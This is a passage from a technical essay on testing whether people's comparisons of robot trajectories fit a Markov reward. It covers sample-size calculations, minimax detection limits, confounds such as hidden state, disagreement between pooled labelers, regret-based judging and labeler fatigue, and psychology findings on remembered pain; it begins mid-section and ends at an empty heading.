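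Makur and Singh also applied the test to a public chatbot leaderboard, where people vote between the answers of two language models. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. They started with the five models that appeared most often, added others two at a time, and repeated the random split many times for each group. For small groups, about 10% of the splits gave a statistic above the threshold. For 21 models, about 60% did, with both the logistic and the bell-curve link.

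This is moderate evidence that one score per chatbot is too simple for the larger group. The 60% is not a significance level, because all the splits reuse the same votes. The experiment also distinguishes which answer came first, whereas the utility model gives both orders the same probabilities. If voters tended to favor the first answer, that would count as evidence against the model even if one score per chatbot were otherwise adequate. To correct for this, Bradley describes adding a parameter that multiplies the odds of whichever item comes first. The same correction makes sense for robot clips shown one after the other or side by side.

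The choice of data matters as much for basketball results. Makur and Singh found that a few recent seasons among 12 teams fit a utility model, but the fit got worse as they added older seasons, presumably because teams change. Singh and Davidov tested nine seasons separately, with all 30 teams, and rejected the utility model in each.

None of this tests for a Markov reward. The matching labeler has a trajectory utility, so the test of Makur and Singh has no reason to reject, however many labels there are. To test the Markov model, the analyst should fit a reward $\hat R$ to the first half of the labels and use the predictions

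$$\hat F^{\,M}_{ij} = F\big((c(\tau_i) - c(\tau_j))\cdot \hat R\big)$$

in the formula for $T$. The simulated labelers that set the threshold must then have Markov rewards, not arbitrary utilities. This fits within the definition that Makur and Singh use, which lets the analyst restrict the utilities to any convex set. The utilities that Markov rewards can produce form such a set, although Makur and Singh don't work out this case.

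The modified test still rejects for cycles and for a wrong link as well as for history dependence. To isolate history dependence, the analyst can compute $T$ with both sets of predictions on the same held-out labels and subtract:

$$T^{M} - T^{U} = \sum_{i,j} \big(\hat F^{\,M}_{ij} - \hat F^{\,U}_{ij}\big)\left(\hat F^{\,M}_{ij} + \hat F^{\,U}_{ij} - \frac{2Z_{ij}}{k_{ij}}\right).$$

Here $U$ marks the utility model's predictions. A positive difference means the Markov model predicts the held-out answers worse. If the labeler picks RR over RB in 8 of 10 held-out answers, and the Markov model predicts 0.56 while the utility model predicts 0.76, this pair adds 0.056. The utility model has more parameters to estimate, so it predicts slightly worse than the Markov model when the reward is Markov. The simulated threshold has to account for this.

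The term that required two labels per pair cancels in the difference, so an analyst with only one label per pair can fit both models to half of the pairs and compare their predictions on the other half, as long as the same trajectories appear in both halves.

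## How many labels a reliable test needs

The test of equal proportions in the last section used 20 labels per question. If the labeler's true probabilities of picking the red lid are 80% on one container and 40% on the other, as in that example, the test rejects a Markov reward about 75% of the time. Detecting weaker effects of history requires many more labels, and a standard formula gives the number in advance.

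### One matched choice

Let $p_R$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of picking the red lid on the red and blue containers, and $\bar p$ their average. The number of labels needed for each question is about

$$k = \frac{\Big(z_1\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_2\sqrt{p_R(1-p_R)+p_B(1-p_B)}\Big)^2}{(p_R-p_B)^2}.$$

Here $z_1 = 1.96$ sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and $z_2 = 0.84$ sets the power at 80%. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the numerator is 3.72 and the denominator is 0.04, so each pair of trajectories needs about 93 labels. For 0.6 and 0.5, each pair needs about 387, so halving the gap between the probabilities roughly quadruples the number of labels. At three to five seconds per label, a person would take 9 to 16 minutes to label both pairs in the first case and 39 to 65 minutes in the second.

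The same effect of history is harder to detect when the answers are nearly certain. The lunch labeler's interaction between container and lid is 2, whether the labeler is choosing containers or lids. When choosing containers, this labeler picks red 73% of the time with a red lid and 27% with a blue one, and about 17 labels per question are enough. When choosing lids, the labeler picks red 98% or 88% of the time, depending on the container, and the test needs about 97 labels per question. Using choices that the labeler finds close therefore reduces the number of labels needed.

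Testing without the assumption of a shared link also takes more labels. If the labeler picks the red lid 70% of the time on one container and 30% on the other, the test of equal proportions needs about 23 labels per question, while the test that requires two significant majorities in opposite directions needs about 50. If the rates are 70% and 50%, there is no reversal for the second test to detect, however many labels are collected.

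### Many choices at once

A researcher will usually test more than one matched choice, and each extra test at the 5% level adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Alternatively, the researcher can add up the squared gaps, each scaled by its expected noise, and run a single test on the total. The table shows how many labels each question needs when every choice has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5.

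| Matched choices | Chance of a false alarm with no correction | Labels per question, separate corrected tests | Labels per question, one pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 93 | 93 |
| 10 | 40% | 158 | 20 |
| 100 | 99% | 222 | 5 |

The corrected tests have 80% power for each choice separately, so they can identify where history matters. For 100 choices they need about 44,000 labels in total, compared with about 1,000 for the pooled test. The pooled test can show only that history matters somewhere, and it works well only if the effect is widespread. If one of the 100 choices depends on history, the pooled test needs nearly 500 labels per question, more than twice as many as the corrected tests.

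### The smallest departure that any test can find

These calculations assume a particular test and a particular effect. Statisticians also ask how small a departure the best possible test could detect when the form of the departure isn't known in advance.

A test's risk is its highest false-alarm rate among labelers who fit the model plus its highest miss rate among labelers whose choice probabilities are at least a distance $\varepsilon$ from the model. The *minimax risk* is the lowest risk that any test can achieve. Deciding by coin toss gives a risk of 1. The *critical threshold* is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the minimax risk falls to a chosen level, which Makur and Singh set at one half.

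They test the utility model and measure $\varepsilon$ as the root-mean-square gap between the labeler's probabilities and those of the closest utility model. The average is over all possible pairs, and the gap counts as zero for pairs that were not compared. For $n$ items and $k$ labels per compared pair, they prove these bounds, up to constant factors.

| Pairs compared | No test is reliable below | Their test is reliable above |
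|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ |
| Neighbors on a square grid whose edges wrap around | $1/\sqrt{n^{7/4}k}$ | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ |
| A single loop through all items | $1/\sqrt{n^2k}$ | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ |

When labelers compare all pairs, the two bounds match. The estimated squared gap for each pair has noise of about $1/k$. As in the pooled test above, these errors partly cancel over roughly $n^2$ pairs, leaving total noise of about $n/k$, while real gaps of size $\varepsilon$ add up to about $n^2\varepsilon^2$. The test can therefore detect the gaps once $\varepsilon^2$ exceeds about $1/(nk)$. Going from 10 items to 40 halves the detectable gap for the same $k$, but raises the number of pairs from 45 to 780.

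When comparisons are sparse, the bounds on the threshold are far apart. A single loop compares only about $n$ pairs, so averaging over all pairs makes the gaps look small. If the gaps are averaged over only the compared pairs, the threshold is between $1/\sqrt{nk}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, which differ by a factor of ten for 100 items.

The bounds assume that every choice probability stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1. They also contain unknown constants, so they can't replace a sample-size calculation. But they show that $k$ need not grow with the number of items. For Bradley-Terry with all pairs compared, Makur and Singh prove that the detectable gap shrinks to zero as items are added, even if $k$ stays constant.

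### Why cycles decide what a test can detect

Only comparisons that form a closed loop can reveal a departure from the utility model. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of each item over the next must sum to zero around such a loop.

The proofs of the lower bounds use loops of comparisons to hide departures from the model. They start with a labeler who tosses a coin on every question, which fits the model with equal utilities. They then divide the compared pairs into separate loops, pick a random direction around each loop, and shift every probability slightly in that direction. Each item gains against one neighbor what it loses against the other, so the best-fitting utilities stay equal. The only sign of the departure is the direction around each loop, which the analyst doesn't know.

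With seven items, the 21 pairs divide into seven triangles, and the triangles' directions can combine in 128 ways. A single loop through all seven items has only two possible directions, and all its labels help determine which is right. With many short loops, a departure can take more forms and is harder to detect, which is why the lower bound is highest when labelers compare every pair.

### When a general test needs exponentially many labels

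This argument comes from *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020). *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu. A person who picks tea twice as often as coffee when offered only those two must still do so when the menu also includes juice. For choices from menus of any size, this condition is equivalent to a utility model of the Bradley-Terry kind.

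A general test has to allow for violations on any menu, and $n$ options form about $2^n$ menus. Seshadri and Ugander prove that a test with low worst-case error needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,2^n}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2}$$

choices, where $\delta$ is the distance from the model that the test should detect. Every two extra options roughly double this number.

The exponential growth doesn't apply to trajectory comparisons, because labelers see only menus of two. For all pairs, the same method gives a lower bound of order $n/\delta^2$ on the total number of labels. Makur and Singh note that this scales the same way as their own result. The exponential bound would matter only if labelers picked the best of several clips and the researcher wanted to cover menus of every size.

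The bound for pairs also applies to testing a Markov reward against every possible alternative, because the coin-tossing labeler fits a Markov reward of zero everywhere, and a labeler who is far from every utility model is also far from every Markov one. But the other labelers in the proof have cyclic preferences, which no history-dependent reward fits either. The bound therefore doesn't determine how many labels it takes to distinguish a history-dependent reward from a Markov one.

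### What is known about the Markov case

Makur and Singh's thresholds don't apply to that question either, because their null hypothesis lets each item have any utility instead of requiring it to be a sum of rewards over steps. Nobody appears to have published a minimax threshold for testing the Markov hypothesis with noisy comparisons, though several results come close.

Fan, Hou and Yu (2024) give the test closest in form, in *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores*. They write each item's utility as $\alpha_i + x_i\cdot\beta$, where $x_i$ lists the item's known features and $\alpha_i$ is whatever the features don't explain. If the items are trajectories and the features are their count vectors, $\beta$ is a Markov reward, and the Markov model is the hypothesis that every $\alpha_i$ is zero. The test estimates each $\alpha_i$, divides it by its standard error and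 compares the largest result with a simulated cutoff.

Fan and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its intended level, but they show the test's power only by simulation. With 200 items, three features and 160 labels on each of about 10,000 pairs, the test always detected five items whose utilities were off by 0.09 to 0.14. Errors of that size change the choice probability for an evenly matched pair by two to four percentage points, but detecting them took about 1.6 million labels.

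Their method also assumes that only a few items depart from the model, but a preference for matching colors could affect half the trajectories in a data set. With only the four container trajectories, an analyst couldn't tell which one departs, because a bonus for RR alone produces the same interaction as a bonus for BB alone.

A Markov reward with the logistic link is also a logistic regression on difference vectors. *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019) gives a general test for such regressions and proves local guarantees on its power, but these guarantees are not minimax thresholds for trajectory comparisons.

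Matched comparisons do have a proven threshold for the number of labels, though it comes from work on a different question. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tests whether two groups of people have the same choice probabilities. The same test can compare one labeler's answers after two different openings. Suppose the robot can choose among $m$ lids, and the labeler compares every pair of lids on a red container and again on a blue one. Under a Markov reward and a shared link, the choice probabilities are the same for both containers.

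With $k \geq 2$ labels per pair on each container, Rastogi and colleagues' test reliably detects a root-mean-square gap of order $1/\sqrt{km}$. No test can reliably detect gaps of a smaller order without assumptions about the labeler. If the labeler's preferences on each container come from utilities, a better test may exist, because the proven lower bound on the detectable gap is then only $1/\sqrt{k\,m^{3/2}}$. The guarantee covers only the openings and endings that the researcher chose to compare.

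More is known about labelers who never make mistakes. If such a labeler has a Markov reward, each answer depends only on which side of a plane the difference vector lies. This kind of rule is called a *halfspace*. In *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) prove that it takes on the order of $D/\varepsilon$ labeled points, drawn at random from an unknown distribution in $D$ dimensions, to distinguish a halfspace from a rule that disagrees with every halfspace on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of points. With 20 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is some multiple of 200.

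Testing for a halfspace takes about as many points as learning one. Chen and colleagues also prove that allowing a test to sometimes reject a true halfspace does not reduce the number of points it needs. The linear program never rejects an error-free Markov labeler, and this guarantee therefore requires few extra labels. However, the lower bound is for the worst distribution of points, and difference vectors from real trajectories may need fewer. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms had earlier proved nearly optimal bounds for halfspaces in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020), and lower bounds for testing whether a system of linear constraints has a solution.

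### New pairs or repeated ones

A researcher with a fixed number of labels has to choose between asking about more pairs and repeating the same ones. A test that makes no assumptions about the labeler needs some repetition. Rastogi and colleagues prove that with at most one label per pair from each group, no test can bring the sum of its two worst-case error rates below one half, even when the groups differ greatly.

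In the lid example, suppose one labeler tosses a coin for every question, while another has firm but arbitrary opinions about each pair of lids, and the opinions for one container are unrelated to those for the other. The two labelers can't be distinguished from single answers, but they can be if every question is asked twice, because the coin tosser gives a different answer half the time. The second labeler's opinions would usually contain many cycles, though, which a trajectory utility rules out. If the labeler has a trajectory utility, single labels can be enough, as they are for the interaction test.

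Beyond the second label, the best balance depends on how much the effect of history varies. Suppose a researcher has 400 labels for matched choices, and the gap between the two probabilities has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across choices. If most answers are fairly close to evenly split, the pooled test has roughly the following power.

| Matched choices | Labels per question | Power |
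|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 100 | 77% |
| 4 | 50 | 81% |
| 10 | 20 | 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 4 | 55% |

A researcher who tests a single choice may happen to pick one where history hardly matters, and then even 200 labels per question won't help. With 50 choices, the noise in each estimate hides most of the gaps.

Seshadri and Ugander describe a similar trade-off for tests of the utility model. Comparing more pairs covers more possible violations but raises the lowest error that any test can achieve. When labels are scarce, they suggest comparing only the pairs along a single loop. They base this on the weak lower bound for a loop, which allows for a good test but doesn't prove that one exists. They concede that this bound is probably not sharp, since it implausibly falls as the loop gets longer. A test on one loop also can't detect violations elsewhere.

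The number of labels needed also depends on which pairs are compared. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 between container and lid with 80% power takes about 500 labels if they are spread over the four pairs that differ in one color, and about 750 if they are spread over all six pairs. The two extra pairs, RR against BB and RB against BR, carry no information about the interaction, because a bonus for matching colors raises RR and BB equally and leaves RB and BR unchanged.

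## Other reasons a Markov reward can be rejected

With enough labels, a test will detect almost any mismatch between the answers and the Markov model, and dependence on history is only one possible cause. The state may omit something the labeler could see, or the answers may come from people who disagree. The labeler may also judge a clip by something other than the reward earned in it, or make mistakes in a pattern the test doesn't allow for.

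### A state that leaves something out

The matching labeler's reward becomes Markov if the state in room two includes the container's color, even though the labeler's preferences haven't changed. A rejection therefore depends on the state description as well as the labeler.

For the container's color, "the state lacks a variable" and "the reward depends on history" mean the same thing. The recorded steps determine the color, so a reward computed using the color from the history gives every trajectory the same return as one computed using a color variable in the state, and no comparison can distinguish them. The same is true of any history-dependent reward, because the state can always include the whole history. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves a version of this for language models. If the features at each word capture everything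 written so far, any score for a whole response can be split into scores for its words.

The two explanations differ when the recorded steps don't determine the missing variable. Suppose some containers are cracked, which the video shows but the log doesn't. If most of the cracked containers are blue, a labeler who dislikes putting good lids on cracked containers will seem to care about color. A researcher can check for this by asking the labeler to compare clips with identical logs. If the labeler consistently prefers one clip, something outside the log matters, and no reward computed from the recorded steps can fit the comparisons, even one with memory.

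Sometimes the labeler can't see the variable either and has to infer it. Suppose filling a clean container is worth 1, filling a dirty one is worth −1 and leaving it empty is worth 0. The labeler thinks a container is 90% likely to be clean if the robot washed it and 40% likely otherwise. Filling it then has an expected value of 0.8 after washing and −0.2 without, so the preference reverses with the opening. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyze this situation. Their remedy is to use the *belief*, meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given everything observed so far, as the state. The expected reward

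$$r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

depends only on the current belief $b$ and the action, so it is Markov again. The beliefs have to come from an estimated model of the environment, however, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct errors in that model.

A caption that states whether the container is clean distinguishes this explanation from a preference about history. If the labeler cares only about cleanliness, washing no longer affects the choice between filling the container and leaving it empty once the caption is added. If the choice still reverses, the labeler cares about the washing itself.

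*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) treats the labeler's internal state as another hidden variable. If the clip causes a mood, as when an early blunder annoys the labeler, the mood's effect on the answer is a form of history dependence. Three hours of labeling can also affect the labeler's mood, but that effect is different because it would occur whatever the clips showed.

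*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of whether the environment's transitions are Markov, which is a separate question from whether the reward is. The test checks whether earlier observations and actions help to predict the next observation once the current observation and action are known. If they do, the researcher adds another past step to the state and repeats the test until it stops rejecting. If the environment has a hidden state, the test can keep rejecting however many steps the researcher adds. The test either assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the current transition or treats the reward as part of the state, so it can't show whether a labeler's reward depends on history.

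Lengthening the state also works for rewards, but a pass is harder to interpret. If the state in room two includes the container's color, each of the four trajectories has a step that the others don't share, so only cycles can make the linear program fail. To learn whether the color was all that mattered, the researcher needs longer trajectories in which the robot makes more choices after the lid.

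### Pooled answers from people who disagree

Most data sets combine answers from many people. Suppose three labelers each have a Markov reward with no discounting, give blue items a reward of zero, and never make mistakes.

| Labeler | Red container | Red lid | RR | RB | BR | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Third | −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

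Two of the three people prefer RR to RB, two prefer RB to BB, and two prefer BB to RR. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no reward of any kind fits them, even though a Markov reward fits each person's own preferences.

Pooling can also create the appearance of history dependence. Suppose the researcher compares RR only with RB, BR, and BB. The majority prefers RR to RB and to BR, but prefers BB to RR. These preferences contain no cycle, but no Markov reward fits them, because the first two require each red item to score higher than its blue counterpart and the third requires the two blue items together to score higher than the two red ones. With many labels in these proportions, the estimated interaction between container and lid is 2.08, and the likelihood-ratio test rejects the Markov model in favor of the utility model.

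Asking all six questions equally often makes the estimated interaction exactly zero, and the remaining misfit comes from cycles. Matched comparisons also correctly show no interaction, since two of the three people choose the red lid on either container.

Matched comparisons can mislead if different people answer the two questions. Suppose one person picks the red lid 90% of the time for any container, and another picks it 20% of the time. If the first person gives 80 of the 100 answers about red containers and 20 of the 100 about blue ones, and the second gives the rest, the pooled share picking the red lid is 76% for red containers and 34% for blue ones. The matched test, with or without a shared link, then rejects a Markov reward. Assigning questions to people at random prevents this, and comparing each person's answers only with that person's other answers corrects for it afterwards.

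When each person has answered too few questions for that, an inequality can still rule out pooling as the explanation. If the same mix of people answers all three questions in a cycle, and each person's ranking is consistent, the three probabilities add up to at most 2, by the same argument as for a single labeler whose preferences vary. The cycle above, with two thirds on each question, adds up to exactly 2. If 80% of people gave each answer, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses this inequality to test individuals, and notes that for up to five options it is necessary and sufficient for such a mixture to exist.

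More generally, when a certificate gives equal weight to $k$ strict preferences, every labeler with a Markov reward disagrees with at least one of them, so the probabilities of the $k$ preferences add up to at most $k-1$. For the matching labeler's two preferences, the limit is 1. If 70% of a group prefers RR to RB and 70% prefers BB to BR, the total is 1.4. If the same people answered both questions, differences between Markov labelers can't explain that total.

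*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) recommends using a mixture of rankings to model one person whose tastes vary from day to day. *Transitivity of preferences* reports that this model fits the data from many studies designed to produce preference cycles.

We should also expect cycles in large pooled data sets. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume that each person ranks the responses at random, with better responses more likely to come first. They prove that with three or more people, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. People probably agree more about robot clips than this model assumes, but one cycle among thousands of pooled comparisons is still weak evidence that any one person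 has cyclic preferences.

A reward fitted to such data depends on which pairs the researcher chose. In the three-person example, the fit puts RR first among RR, RB and BB if nobody compares BB with RR, but puts RB first if nobody compares RR with RB. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point with three types of annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley-Terry fit with a free score for each response ranks responses by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a fit combines people's preferences this way when the data don't record who answered.

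### Which misfit a better state can remove

Dong and colleagues separate the misfit caused by missing features from the misfit caused by disagreement. They compare a fitted reward with an ideal predictor that knows the pooled probability $\bar p$ for every pair. The fitted reward's excess cross-entropy loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, F(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

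Here $\tilde p$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs with the same features, $F(\Delta r)$ is the fitted reward's prediction, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability predicts another. The embedding loss arises when different responses have the same features, and the agreement cost when no assignment of one score to each response can reproduce the averages.

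In the paper's example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability ⅔. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 ln 2, or 2.08, whereas under any reward they would add up to zero. If the only feature has the same value for the first and third responses, every average $\tilde p$ is one half. A constant reward reproduces these averages, so all the excess loss is embedding loss, about 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses. If a second feature is added that distinguishes all three responses, the excess loss stays at 0.057 but is now all agreement cost.

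On simulated data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that richer features lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. Their proof shows only that a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They also found that the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Extra features can't by themselves raise the lowest achievable loss, since a reward need not depend on them, so any increase must come from restrictions on the reward or from imperfect fitting.

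The linear program counts misfit as a failure whether it comes from a missing variable or from cycles in the pooled answers. A more detailed state, which is the equivalent of richer features for trajectories, can remove the first kind of misfit but not the second. If the misfit persists even when the state includes the whole history, the analyst should look at who gave the labels and how they made mistakes.

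### Judging decisions or prospects

Labelers may also judge a clip by something other than the reward collected in it, such as the reward they expect after it ends. Suppose a labeler cares only about whether lunch reaches the customer without spilling, which is worth 10, but the clips end in room two, before the delivery. The labeler expects a matching lid to hold 90% of the time and a mismatched one 30%, so RR and BB have an expected value of 9, while RB and BR have 3. This labeler has the same preferences as the matching labeler, but they come from a Markov reward for a clean delivery and a belief about lids.

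Longer clips can distinguish the two labelers. If the clips continue through delivery and every lunch arrives intact, the labeler who cares about spills has no preference between lids, but the matching labeler still has one.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge the quality of decisions. One of its examples compares a car speeding toward a wall, in a clip that ends before the crash, with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second shows better driving. The paper measures this by *regret*. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best expected return after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a clip is

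$$\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and the labeler tends to prefer the clip with less of it. This model predicted the paper's human labels better than total reward did.

Comparing trajectories by regret doesn't by itself cause a rejection. Each term of the regret depends only on the current state and action, so a Markov reward can represent the negative of their sum, and the comparisons still pass the linear program. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that an ordinary fit to these comparisons estimates the *optimal advantage*, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, instead of the reward. If the advantages are exact, using them as rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

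Regret can cause a rejection when the comparisons come from several environments. Suppose a robot loses one point per step, and turning left in the hall is the short way to the kitchen in one house and the long way in another. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the left turn in the first house and the right turn in the second. If the state records only that the robot is in the hall, the two difference vectors cancel, so no Markov reward fits both preferences. Running the linear program on each house separately removes this contradiction, but it would not remove a reversal due to history, which occurs within a single house.

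A Markov reward can be rejected because labelers judge outcomes that depend on luck. Suppose a robot pushes a door, which opens in one clip and jams in another, and both clips end there. The recorded states and actions are identical, so a strict preference for the first clip is enough to rule out every reward that depends only on state and action. A labeler who judges decisions would call it a tie. Letting the reward also depend on the next state resolves the inconsistency. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* conjectures that people can judge in either way, and that training or the labeling interface can influence which one they use, so clear instructions may help.

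Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that labelers add what they expect to happen after the clip. The score of a clip that ends in state $s_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ reflects the labeler's beliefs, which may be wrong. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and the labeler wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. This labeler may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. A method based on regret that assumes correct beliefs would conclude that the left edge is itself rewarding.

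Marklund and Van Roy solve this by fitting $r$ and $V$ together. They prove under two axioms that the resulting $r$ ranks complete futures as the labeler does, even if the labeler's beliefs are wrong. Fitting $V$ adds one entry to the linear program's count vector for each possible final state. If the comparisons fail without these entries and pass with them, the labeler's expectations are enough to explain the failure, provided the larger program could still have failed. The method requires those expectations to depend only on the recorded final state. In the delivery example they depend on the container's color, which the state omits, so the researcher needs longer clips.

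A researcher can avoid most of these problems by comparing complete episodes in a deterministic environment. If two trajectories start in the same state and both run until the task ends, the labeler doesn't have to imagine what happens next, and comparing their regret gives the same answer as comparing their total reward.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Even when a labeler judges total reward, the layout of the questions can produce a false reversal. Suppose a labeler doesn't care about lids but picks the clip on the left 65% of the time. If the software always puts the clip with matching colors on the left, the labeler picks the red lid 65% of the time on a red container and 35% of the time on a blue one. With enough labels, even the matched test without a shared link rejects a Markov reward.

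If the software chooses the sides at random, both shares are 50%. In existing data, the analyst can compare the answers between the two orders if both occur. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which tests AI models on choices between gambles, analyzes the two orders separately before averaging them.

Labelers can also make patterned mistakes because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Any fixed link function implies *strong stochastic transitivity*. For example, if a labeler picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. A review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* found many violations of this rule, but little evidence that people violate the weaker rule that majority preferences contain no cycles. A test that assumes one link for all pairs may therefore reject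 a Markov reward for reasons unrelated to history.

RR and RB differ in one color, while RB and BR differ in both, so the second pair may be harder to judge. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* describes experiments in which error rates, estimated separately for each pair of gambles, ranged from a few percent to more than 20%. Repeating each question shows whether error rates differ in this way. If they do, the analyst can use the link-free test.

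Fatigue creates a false difference when the two halves of a matched comparison are labeled at different times. Suppose an alert labeler picks the red lid 80% of the time on any container. After two hours, the labeler guesses on half the questions, which lowers the share to 65%. If all the questions about red containers come first, a test of equal proportions with 138 labels per question wrongly rejects a Markov reward about 80% of the time. The link-free test avoids this error because guessing moves the share toward one half but never past it.

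A change in what the labeler values could move the probability of a wrong label past one half. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain may change which responses labelers reward, as well as making them careless. If labelers all work under similar conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, and adding more labelers won't average the shift away. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but don't measure the effect, and most of the public evidence on strain comes from safety labeling and content moderation. They also note that available data sets usually lack records of time on task and breaks, which makes the problem hard to detect afterwards.

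A researcher collecting new labels can mix the two questions at random within each session and record the time of each answer. Fatigue then affects both questions equally and shows up as a difference between early and late answers to the same question. A preference that depends on history still shows up as a difference between openings at the same point in the session.

Inattention can also hide history dependence. A matching labeler who skips the first half of each clip never sees the container, so has no reason to choose different lids for different containers. Experimenters can identify these labelers by occasionally asking what color the container was.

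## What human judgments of trajectories show

Nobody appears to have run the linear program, or a statistical test of a Markov reward, on people's comparisons of trajectories. The evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to judge painful or pleasant sequences, and from machine-learning researchers who trained reward models with memory. Much of this evidence suggests that people do more than add up the value of each step, but most of the studies lack a comparison that could rule out a Markov reward.

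### Remembered pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 °C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. If each student had chosen by tossing a coin, 22 or more would have picked the longer trial only 2.5% of the time.

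Choosing the longer trial is compatible with a sum of rewards over steps, even though that trial contains everything in the shorter one plus more discomfort. For example, a reward of −1 for each second at 14 °C and +0.1 for each second of warmer water fits the choice. The trials differ only in the last 30 seconds of the longer one, so the choice shows only that those seconds were worth more than whatever followed the shorter trial.

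To rule out a Markov reward, the experimenters would also have needed to offer the last 30 seconds alone, against no immersion. Suppose a student who chose the longer trial turns this down. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor per second, the first choice's difference vector is $\gamma^{60}$ times the counts for the warming water, and the second's is minus those counts. The two vectors cancel when weighted by 1 and $\gamma^{60}$, so no Markov reward fits both choices. Most people would presumably refuse the last 30 seconds alone, but a rating of discomfort during the trial can't replace the comparison. The state would also have to record how cold the hand already is, because a numb hand may feel the warmer water differently.

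Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 colonoscopy patients, whose procedures lasted from four minutes to over an hour. Patients reported their pain every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The average of their pain at the worst and final moments correlated with the overall rating at about 0.67, while duration correlated with it at only about 0.03. Psychologists call the first pattern the *peak-end rule* and the second *duration neglect*.

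No Markov reward function fits the preferences of someone who follows the peak-end rule exactly. Consider three-minute procedures with a pain level of 2 or 8 in each minute. This person prefers 2-2-2 to 8-2-2, so a minute at level 2 must have a higher reward than a minute at level 8. But they rate 8-8-2 and 8-2-2 as equally bad, because both have the same peak and end, and this is only possible if the two rewards are equal. The colonoscopy data contain no such pair of judgments, because each patient rated only one procedure. A correlation across patients doesn't show how any one patient would compare two procedures.

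In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman controlled for differences between patients by randomly assigning 682 of them to an ordinary procedure or one with a few extra minutes of milder discomfort at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 versus 4.9 out of 10). As with the cold water, this result is consistent with a Markov reward if the extra minutes have a positive value.

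A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?*, found that the peak-end average correlated with people's overall ratings at about 0.58, but the average of all moments predicted the ratings about as well. Ranking by that average is easy to reconcile with a Markov reward because, for trajectories of equal length, it gives the same order as ranking by the undiscounted sum. Most robot comparisons use clips of equal length, so duration neglect alone would not make them inconsistent with a Markov reward.

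### Sequences chosen in advance

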